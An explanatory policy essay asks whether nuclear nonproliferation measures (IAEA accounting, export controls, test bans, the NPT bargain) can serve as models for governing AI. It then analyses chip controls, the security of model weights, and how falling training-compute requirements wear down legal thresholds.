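# Nonproliferation demands for AI when capabilities spread within months

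## Why nuclear material can be controlled and what an AI model is made of

Nuclear nonproliferation is the effort to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to states and groups that do not have them. Its main treaty dates from 1968, and nine states have the bomb today. People who want to restrict artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow its vocabulary and sometimes propose copies of its institutions. Nuclear bombs need a material that is hard to make and possible to count. Whether the same approach works for AI depends on whether anything in AI plays the same part.

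### What a bomb needs

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. Very few materials can sustain this chain reaction. The two that matter for weapons are highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium, together called fissile material here. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes the shortage of this material as the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. The basic designs date back to the bombs of 1945. One slams two pieces of highly enriched uranium together, and the other squeezes a sphere of fissile material until it explodes.

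Traces of uranium occur in almost all soil, rock and water, but only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which weapons need. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by the tiny difference in their mass. The usual machine is the gas centrifuge, which spins a uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards. One centrifuge raises the share of uranium-235 only slightly, so operators link many of them into a cascade. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to between 3.5 and 5 per cent. Uranium counts as highly enriched from 20 per cent upwards, and weapons makers usually enrich it to 90 per cent or more.

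Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Reactors make it when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically. This is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but spent fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling.

Producing nuclear material takes large buildings with a lot of power and cooling, and some of the work gives off detectable emissions. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, contrast this with the last step, assembling the weapon, which can happen unnoticed in a small laboratory. Monitoring has therefore long concentrated on the production of the material.

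North Korea's newest enrichment plant shows how much outsiders can see. *Suspected Uranium Enrichment Building at Yongbyon Complete* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses satellite images to trace the building's construction from December 2024, when the first square holes for its footings were visible. It measures the building at about 120 by 48 metres and identifies the cooling units and the line of pylons bringing electricity. In August 2026 inspectors matched satellite images with photographs from North Korean state media and identified an enrichment plant with room for up to 28 cascades, according to ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA: North Korea builds new uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon* (2026). Monitoring gave outsiders warning but did not stop construction, which would have required someone to act on that warning.

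The warning is not certain either. Inspectors largely missed Iraq's secret programme until 1991, and Allison and Herzog expect 3D printing and AI to shrink the footprint of future programmes.

### What inspectors count

Nuclear material is controlled under the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in force since 1970. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, 191 states have joined. The five members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to give weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to acquire them, and to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out these safeguards. It checks a state's declared holdings against the agency's own measurements, seals containers, runs cameras and takes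 samples. No member may export fissile material, or equipment specially designed for producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is placed under safeguards. In exchange, the treaty confirms a right to civil nuclear power and commits every member to negotiate towards disarmament. A member can leave on three months' notice.

Diplomacy around the treaty is in poor shape. Its 2026 review conference ended in deadlock over Iran, after deadlocks in 2015 and 2022 (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). Inspections continue anyway. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 sites.

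How often inspectors need to visit depends on how much material could make a bomb and how fast a state could use it. The IAEA sets a "significant quantity" for each material, roughly the amount from which it can't rule out someone making a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal bomb parts, assuming everything else was ready.

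| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of contained uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds |
| Uranium-233 (bred from thorium) | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds |
| Plutonium still in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months |
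| Uranium below 20 per cent, including natural uranium | 75 kg of contained uranium-235 (10 tonnes if natural, 20 tonnes if depleted) | 3–12 months |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 3–12 months |

These are working figures. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that a significant quantity is not the minimum needed for a bomb, and that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. Adopting the lower number would mean inspecting about twice as often, and the agency is short of money, so even the nuclear threshold depends partly on budget. But it is still a specific number of kilograms, and a plant is either above or below it.

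Nuclear material can be counted, but most of the world's highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium is outside international safeguards. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from an international panel of independent experts, estimates that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. International safeguards covered less than 8 tonnes of the uranium, and safeguards or other monitoring covered 165 tonnes of the plutonium. Most of the rest belongs to states that already have nuclear weapons. Inspectors concentrate on states without them, where they cover all the highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium in the panel's accounts.

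Inspectors can check whether any of Iran's enriched uranium is missing only because the IAEA estimated the stock before they lost access to it. Before the fighting, the estimate was 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a little over ten significant quantities. Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites* reported a year later that the agency had lost access to key sites after the Israeli and US strikes of June 2025. In late June 2026 the agency's head said that an interim US-Iranian accord entitled inspectors to return, days after an Iranian minister had denied any such plan. According to Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*, they would first check the seals and see whether anything was missing.

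### What goes into an AI model, and what comes out

A current AI model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. To train a language model, a developer feeds it text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and shifts every weight a little to reduce the error. After repeating this over trillions of words, the developer has the finished product, a set of weights that lets the model write, translate or program.

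*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms (the methods of building and training a network), compute, and skilled people to combine them. Compute is processing, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone who has them can pass them on and still keep them, and skilled people change employers. A better algorithm can also substitute for more hardware. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, came from researchers with about as much data and compute as others already had. Only compute depends on physical equipment, since the most capable models need thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre.

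Training a model with one trillion weights, all used at every step, on 20 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. A chip that manages 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, a good working rate for the best hardware of 2023, would need some 9,500 years to do this. Ten thousand such chips would need about eleven months. These figures leave out failed experiments, salaries and the data. At two bytes per weight, the trained model is a two-terabyte file, which fits on a drive that anyone can buy and copies over a one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours.

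No stage of a nuclear programme works that way. A state that gives away a kilogram of highly enriched uranium has a kilogram less, and a recipient who wants a second bomb has to obtain more material. A developer whose model weights leak still has them, and so does everyone the thief passes them to. The new owner of a copy needs chips to run it, and many chips to serve a large number of users at once, but running a model takes far less compute than training it.

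What outsiders can do with a model depends on whether they can get the weights. A closed model's weights are not released, so outsiders send requests to the developer's service or to a company licensed to host the model. The operator can refuse a customer, keep records, change the safeguards or switch the model off. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it, including by training away its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. The developer can publish a better version later but cannot recall the first. Rivals can still narrow a closed model's lead by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation.

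### Whether AI has a counterpart to enriched uranium

Several leaders of AI companies, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have pointed to the IAEA as a model for governing AI. The defence scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn replied in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Their central objection concerns excludability, the degree to which anyone can keep others from a resource. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Fissile material met that condition, but they argue that nothing in AI does.

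Chips are the part of AI most like nuclear material, and Horowitz and Kahn concede that a handful of firms dominate their design and production. But they think this allows only weak control, because smugglers have moved advanced chips into China, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given result. They also argue that even the oldest and crudest nuclear weapon changes a state's standing, whereas AI becomes more useful gradually. If an open-weight model slightly behind the best is good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, guarding the best model does little to limit those uses.

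Uranium ore is widespread, but states have lacked the industrial capacity to enrich it. This weakens the argument of Horowitz and Kahn, who write as if nuclear control rested on scarce minerals in a few places. Advanced chips are also scarce for industrial reasons, so the two cases are more alike than they allow. However, every bomb still takes kilograms of plutonium, even if better design can make a stock go further, whereas the compute needed for a fixed level of AI ability keeps falling, and once someone releases the weights, nobody has to repeat the training. Horowitz and Kahn's conclusion is also narrower than their title. They accept that export controls provide some time before competitors catch up, but reject the idea of locking the technology down permanently.

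Sastry and colleagues had made the same comparison a year earlier, in an appendix to their case for governing AI through compute, and found it encouraging on the whole. Uranium ore is processed and enriched to make fuel or bomb material, and silicon is made into chips that are used to train models. Both processes are slow and expensive, both lead to products with peaceful and harmful uses, and outsiders could monitor either one. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company, while each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

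They acknowledge that the analogy between chips and nuclear material is imperfect. Chips process data as centrifuges process uranium, so a chip's closer counterpart is the centrifuge, and a data centre's is the enrichment plant. Chips are not radioactive, which makes them harder to detect at a border and rules out many of the techniques that nuclear inspectors use. The release of a model's weights also has no nuclear equivalent. Knowing how a bomb works has rarely been enough to build one, because the builder still needs the material. A person with moderate skill who downloads a model's weights can use the model without training it, and so without the training chips on which the whole scheme of control depends.

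The centrifuge comparison supports Horowitz and Kahn more than Sastry and colleagues' optimism suggests. Nuclear inspectors can monitor both the plant and the enriched uranium it produces, because the uranium stays heavy, scarce and measurable wherever it goes. With AI, inspectors can monitor the data center where a model is trained, but once the weights leave it, controls on chips can only limit who trains the next model and how many copies people run. Sastry and colleagues partly accept this, suggesting that controls on compute may influence when a capability reaches people, but not whether it does.

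Specialists use the term "chokepoint" for an input that a capability requires and that few suppliers control. Fissile material was an unusually good one. Anyone weighing a demand to restrict AI can begin by looking for the chokepoint it relies on, which may be chips, a file that only one company holds, or a method that nobody else has worked out yet. Some demands have no chokepoint, and some rely on one that will be gone within the year.

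## What nuclear campaigns demanded and what each demand relied on

Governments and campaigners trying to limit nuclear weapons have made at least six demands. They wanted inspectors to account for nuclear material, states to stop producing it for weapons, exporters to restrict sales, and owners to guard their stocks. They also wanted a ban on test explosions and a bargain that gave states peaceful nuclear technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons. Only some of these demands relied on fissile material being scarce, so AI's lack of a comparable material weakens the case for copying some of them more than others.

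### Counting, capping and guarding the material

Nuclear inspection consists largely of accounting for nuclear material. A state divides its plants into areas and keeps an account for each. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. The model agreement that the IAEA uses with treaty members calls this accounting a measure "of fundamental importance", with seals and cameras as a supplement. The agency must state how much material is unaccounted for in each area and how accurate that figure is. Mines are exempt, and the full procedures start only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or turn into fuel.

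Measurement error limits what inspectors can learn from a plant's nuclear material accounts. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors at a plant of that size therefore depend heavily on seals and cameras.

Inspections also have to be quick. In July 2025, when a check was already overdue, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by 19 November 2026. The only inspections of the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Accounting for nuclear material needs the state's cooperation, and a missed inspection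 can serve at most as a warning.

Inspectors also cannot account for nuclear material that a state has never declared. The IAEA concluded that three undeclared locations in Iran had been part of a structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared material. Since 1997 states have been able to sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The EU (2026) calls these protocols indispensable for credible assurance that a state has no hidden material or activities.

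Campaigners have also asked for a fissile material cutoff treaty, which would end production for weapons everywhere, including in the states that already have them. This would be among the easiest demands to verify, because enrichment and reprocessing plants are large and inspectors would mostly be extending what the IAEA already does in states without the bomb. The size of an arsenal depends on the material available, and Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate arsenals partly from how much each state has probably produced. The UN General Assembly called for a cutoff in 1993. The United States, Russia, Britain and France say they have stopped producing for weapons, but there is still no treaty. Pakistan has blocked talks, arguing that a cutoff that ignored existing stocks would lock in India's advantage.

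Physical protection means guarding existing nuclear material against theft. A 1980 convention set standards for protecting shipments between countries, and a later amendment extended it to material stored or used within a country. Each state guards its own sites, and international inspectors do not routinely check the guards. It still helps that the material can be counted, because a theft leaves a gap in the accounts. Small repeated thefts are harder to spot, so Kikuchi (2017), in *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material*, calls for accounting systems that can detect an insider who takes a little at a time.

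### Suppliers, explosions and a bargain

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on lists of restricted goods and the conditions for selling them. The lists cover reactors, enrichment equipment and, since 1992, many ordinary industrial goods that a weapons programme could use. This control depends on specialised equipment more than on the material itself. Each exporter can check its own licences and customs records without sending anyone to the buyer's country, but a single capable supplier outside the group can sell what the members refuse to.

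A test ban relies on detecting explosions rather than controlling nuclear material. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. Its monitoring network detects shocks in the ground, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and samples the air for radioactive particles. These signals cross borders whether or not the testing state agrees to inspection. The network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, although the yield was below a kiloton.

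Very small explosions are harder to detect. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States accuses China of a prohibited test in 2020, and that the United States, Britain and France want better ways to detect tests of any yield. The test ban treaty is also not in force, because several states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so. And a state can build a simple bomb without testing one. The United States dropped an untested design on Hiroshima, and there is no conclusive public evidence that Israel has tested a weapon, though SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm peace research institute, estimates that it has 90 warheads. A test ban mainly hinders states that want smaller or more powerful weapons than the basic designs.

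The Non-Proliferation Treaty relied on an exchange in which states without nuclear weapons accepted inspection in return for civil technology and a promise of disarmament. Inspectors could check the civil half of this exchange because suppliers could make fuel and reactors conditional on safeguards. The disarmament promise contains no number or date. At the 2026 review conference, the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft, as Flatoff and Kimball describe. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals, had expired that February without a replacement, which also ended the declarations that outsiders had used to check their estimates.

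### What the demands achieved

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine states have them. SIPRI estimates that in January 2026 Russia had 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042, China 620, France 370, Britain 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea 60. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined but later left.

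Allison and Herzog credit the nonproliferation regime with limiting the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. They are probably right in part, but control of material can't be the whole explanation. SIPRI points out that every state with a civil nuclear industry is capable of producing fissile material. Many of those states have stayed unarmed for other reasons as well, such as an alliance with a nuclear power, the risk of sanctions or opposition at home. There is no good way to determine how much each factor contributed.

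Abdul Qadeer Khan's career shows how badly controls on information and equipment could fail. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to a European enrichment company, and took home centrifuge designs that Pakistan used to build its enrichment programme. He later ran a network of middlemen and workshops, some of them in countries outside the suppliers' group, that sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea until it was exposed in 2003 and 2004. But the buyers still had to enrich uranium themselves. Iran had centrifuge drawings by 1987 but did not announce until 2006 that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade. Libya gave up its programme without getting an enrichment plant to work.

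In North Korea, accounting for nuclear material worked but enforcement failed. Inspectors' samples in 1992 indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until the deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, fourteen years after other governments learned of the discrepancy.

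South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six, dismantled them around 1990, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. After its government admitted to the programme in 1993, inspectors compared its production records with the enriched uranium it still held. Because the bombs had contained a measurable amount of uranium, the inspectors could check with some confidence that none were left. Inspection only confirmed a decision to disarm that the government had already made as its security and politics were changing.

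Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation has required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and military confrontation, according to Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly over a nuclear programme that turned out not to exist. Iranian nuclear sites were bombed in June 2025 and hit again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). SIPRI judged that the 2025 attacks undermined their own goal because they ended continuous monitoring of Iran's sites.

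Overall, controlling nuclear material slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, often by many years, but did not stop a state that was determined and willing to pay.

### The line between civil and military work

The bargain was possible because a state could have nuclear power without having a bomb. Klyman and Piliero argue in *AI and the A-bomb* (2024) that this separation of civil from military programmes makes nuclear nonproliferation much easier, and that AI lacks it. A power station can run on low-enriched fuel that is useless in a weapon, and its operator does not need to enrich uranium to bomb grade or reprocess spent fuel. US nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries take advantage of this separation.

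The claim that reprocessing has no peaceful purpose is too strong. Some countries extract plutonium to make new reactor fuel, and SIPRI counts only about 140 tonnes, a quarter of the world's separated plutonium, as in weapons or available for them. Enrichment also has both uses, since the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. Enriching natural uranium to 5 per cent takes roughly three-quarters of the separation work needed to reach 90 per cent. The legal boundary does not exactly follow the division between civil and military use either. The IAEA's model agreement lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a non-explosive military use, which in practice means submarine reactors.

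Still, there is a line that inspectors can find with instruments. They can measure the enrichment of a uranium sample, and a state that declares 5 per cent but has made 60 has to explain the discrepancy.

AI has no equivalent measurement. Klyman and Piliero observe that a system that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and that it has no separate peaceful and harmful modes. Similarly, a model that finds software flaws does the same work for an engineer who repairs them as for a criminal who exploits them. Whether the use is harmful depends on who is asking and what they do with the answer, and an inspector can't determine either from the model's weights. Restricting the model therefore also restricts its legitimate users, whereas nuclear suppliers could sell reactors while withholding enrichment plants.

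Treaty safeguards bind governments, which control or license nuclear industries. Pan and Cheng (2025), in *Unleashing AI for Peace*, argue that methods designed for state-controlled activities suit AI poorly because companies are making most of the advances. An AI treaty would have to work through national laws that bind those companies.

### The AI counterparts

The most detailed attempt to apply the nuclear demands to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. It proposes deterring rival great powers by threatening sabotage, and reserves nonproliferation for "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. It says the Non-Proliferation Treaty united the powers to keep fissile material from terrorists, but the treaty's text is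 about states. A closer precedent, which the paper also cites, is the Nunn–Lugar programme, through which the United States helped secure weapons material in Russia after the Soviet collapse.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a nonproliferation plan with three parts. One of them, compute security, would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer, though firms with a strong compliance record could earn an exemption if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to check the chips against the records, tamper-evident cameras would show that the chips were still there, and owners would have to prove that they had scrapped old ones. Changes to the chips' built-in software could add further checks. A chip could estimate its position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres,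 and shut down in the wrong country. It could also require regular renewal of its permission to run, or refuse to connect to chips outside an approved list. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on chips because they argue that compute largely determines capability, citing a correlation of over 95 per cent between the compute used to train a model and its benchmark performance.

Information security is meant to protect model weights and research ideas from well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders. Developers would limit access to the few employees who need it, vet staff more thoroughly and get intelligence from governments about hackers' methods. Hendrycks and colleagues consider security against a rival superpower implausible, partly because it would drive out the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies. They think releasing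 weights publicly could be much worse than theft by a rival state, and propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist.

The remaining lever, AI security, applies to people who use a model through its developer's service. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities, so that a virologist with a legitimate need could get capabilities that an anonymous account could not. Governments would test these safeguards. Developers would be presumed partly responsible if someone used their model to cause great harm. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to licensing because good practice changes every year. The precedents come mostly from outside arms control, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders by companies.

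| Nuclear demand | What made it checkable | AI counterpart | What the AI version relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and accounting | Material that inspectors can weigh and sample | A register of advanced chips and inspection of data centres (compute security) | Chips that officials can identify and trace after sale |
| End to fissile production | Large enrichment and reprocessing plants | A halt to training beyond a stated level (none of the three levers) | Training that needs large data centres, and a way to measure what happens inside |
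| Supplier controls | Specialised goods and exporters' records | Export licences for chips and the tools that make them (compute security) | A small number of suppliers whose governments enforce similar rules |
| Physical protection | Known stocks, with losses visible in the accounts | Protection of weights and research ideas (information security) | Few holders, and no public copy |
| Test ban | Explosions that sensors can detect from abroad | A ban on releasing weights above a danger threshold (information security) | Tests that reveal the capability before release |
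| Treaty bargain | Civil supply on condition of safeguards | Wider access for users who identify themselves and accept monitoring (AI security) | A supervised service better than any model people can run unsupervised |

Two of these pairs match less closely than the others. *Superintelligence Strategy* contains no counterpart to the production cutoff, since Hendrycks and colleagues think voluntary pauses by industry cannot end the race between states, and they expect the threat of sabotage to restrain the most dangerous projects. People who want a pause have to find a way to verify it elsewhere, though the paper's claim that satellites can easily find undeclared data centres would help them. The match with the test ban is also partial. Anyone can see that a developer has published a model's weights, much as sensors abroad can register an explosion. But a nuclear test ban forbids all explosions,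 regardless of how dangerous each would be, whereas a ban on releasing certain models has to specify which capability, at what level, makes a model subject to the ban.

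## Choosing the target: the most advanced systems or a fixed level of capability

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes fixed-capability targets from frontier targets. A fixed capability is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. A ban on releasing models with a particular dangerous ability has this kind of target, and it applies to that ability for as long as the ban lasts, whoever builds the model. The frontier is the most capable models in existence at a given time. If a policy targets the frontier, as a reporting duty on the world's largest training runs does, the models it covers change every year.

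Toner's argument against nonproliferation as an answer to misuse is that training the best model in the world takes more compute every year, while the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls steeply once somebody has reached it. She asks readers to imagine that advances in nuclear technology kept lowering the amount of uranium, and the level of enrichment, needed for a small bomb. At first inspectors would only have to track large stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains a little uranium. Each year the inspections would intrude on more people and catch less. Toner thinks AI has developed this way, though nuclear technology has not. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

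### What cheaper training does for followers and leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why the costs diverge in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, developers buy compute and use algorithms to turn it into performance. Both steps get more efficient over time. Training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

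Pilz and his co-authors call the first result of this the access effect. A given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The second is the performance effect. A given budget buys a better model, which helps the richest developers too. They illustrate both with a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some "Capability X". The large developer can do so after one round of improvements, the company after a second, and the individual after a third, by which time the large developer's models are far beyond X.

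AI can therefore spread widely while the leaders stay ahead, and evidence of one is not evidence against the other. In practice the leaders' advantage is larger than the simple model implies, because they have increased their spending faster than others and keep many of their best methods secret. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The advantage shrinks where better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and since then efficiency gains have mostly helped the followers.

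A government that supervises the biggest spenders will usually be watching the right companies when a dangerous capability first appears, but some specialised models are exceptions. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3. They suggest that similar biological tools could help someone design a weapon, and a rule for large training runs would not cover them.

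### How fast the compute requirement falls

Suppose a capability first appears in a model trained with C₀ FLOP. After t years, training a new model with the same capability takes

C(t) = C₀ / rᵗ

where r is catch-up progress, the factor by which the requirement falls each year. If r is 3, a capability that took 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two years. Rearranging the formula gives the time until the requirement reaches some lower level C, which is log(C₀/C) / log r.

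Better algorithms and training data count towards r, but cheaper chips do not. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar has risen by 49 per cent a year since 2023, so the dollar cost falls by a factor of about 1.5 times r. The formula also assumes that followers train their own models. Followers can skip that step if someone publishes the weights, so the measured lag between closed and open-weight models can be much shorter than the formula gives.

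The best-known estimate of r is 3, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 64. Ho and colleagues (2024) got it by fitting a statistical model to data on language models from 2012 to 2023. The estimate covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, the later stages that teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems.

People sometimes cite a second estimate of 3, from Gundlach and colleagues, as confirmation of the first. But as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out, that figure concerns the cost of running a model of a given quality, not the cost of training one. Gundlach and colleagues studied training in a separate paper, using experiments on small models with older and newer designs. Their results imply 2.23 a year for models trained with 10²³ FLOP, though their largest experiments used only 10¹⁸ FLOP.

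Aaron Scher, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reached much higher figures in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher used the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on an index that averages ten benchmarks. For each score level, Scher selected the models that reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a line to their compute against release date, whose slope gives r for that level. The median across levels was 16, and an average weighted toward the better-documented levels was 57, which Scher rounds to 60.

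Two models from Alibaba show that such speeds are possible. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher, with around a tenth of the training compute. That corresponds to an r of about 40, although one pair of models from one company is weak evidence of the general rate.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted the method and first suspected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. Their developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model would look efficient beside them. When Scher reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that his original claim was wrong, but still thought the average had changed a lot for the removal of only two models.

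Shah's more serious objection was to the spread of the results. Depending on the score level and on which compute estimates Scher included, r ranged from 1.15 to more than 19,000, and including Grok 4 produced values in the billions or higher. Scher agreed that nobody should trust a particular number from the method. Scher expected an r of 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 200. Even the lower results were mostly above 3.

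Shah also gave reasons to think the estimates were too high. Developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, and test questions leak into training data. Recent "reasoning" models also do more computing each time someone uses them, which offsets some of the savings in training. Scher accepted the points about benchmarks, but counted reasoning as real progress and thought running costs were too small to matter much for catastrophic risk. He cited research in which each successful software exploit cost about $24. Shah agreed that running costs would hardly matter for a catastrophic task, but thought current models were too far from being able to carry one out for those costs to be ignored.

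Scher seems right about this where the worry is misuse, since an attacker may need a model to succeed only once, whereas a business has to pay for every use. The two ended up fairly close on the overall rate. Each forecast how much less compute it would take, a year later, to match the score of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025. Scher's central forecast was 20 times less and Shah's about 13 times less, though Shah thought this measure would overstate true catch-up progress. Shah also thought a factor of 3 was too low.

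A later review for Epoch AI, by an author who had worked on some of the estimates, gives a best guess of 10 for r, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. It also questions what the estimates measure, because an r of 10 would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which were released almost six years apart but are not that different in design.

Better training data probably explains part of the gap. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, that is a gain of about 44 times over six years, or an r of only 1.9. But they trained with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP and studied only pretraining, so this is a low estimate for large modern models.

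Some improvements also help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A group with only a few chips would gain little from such a method, so an r measured on large models may not hold for small ones.

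Distillation, which trains a smaller model to copy a larger one, also complicates estimates of r. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities for 3 per cent of the training compute. Estimates of r usually count only the smaller model's compute, so r partly reflects followers' access to stronger models and would fall if developers could prevent the copying.

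### What this does to a legal threshold

Laws often use training compute to decide which models to cover. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, this threshold covers that model, but it no longer covers new models with the same capability once developers can train them with a tenth of the compute.

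The last column below applies the formula to a much smaller compute budget, 5 × 10²² FLOP, about what eight of the best chips of 2023 could do in six months.

| Catch-up progress (r) | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP | From 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 years | 6.9 years |
| 10 | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| 20 | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 60 | 7 months | 1.9 years |

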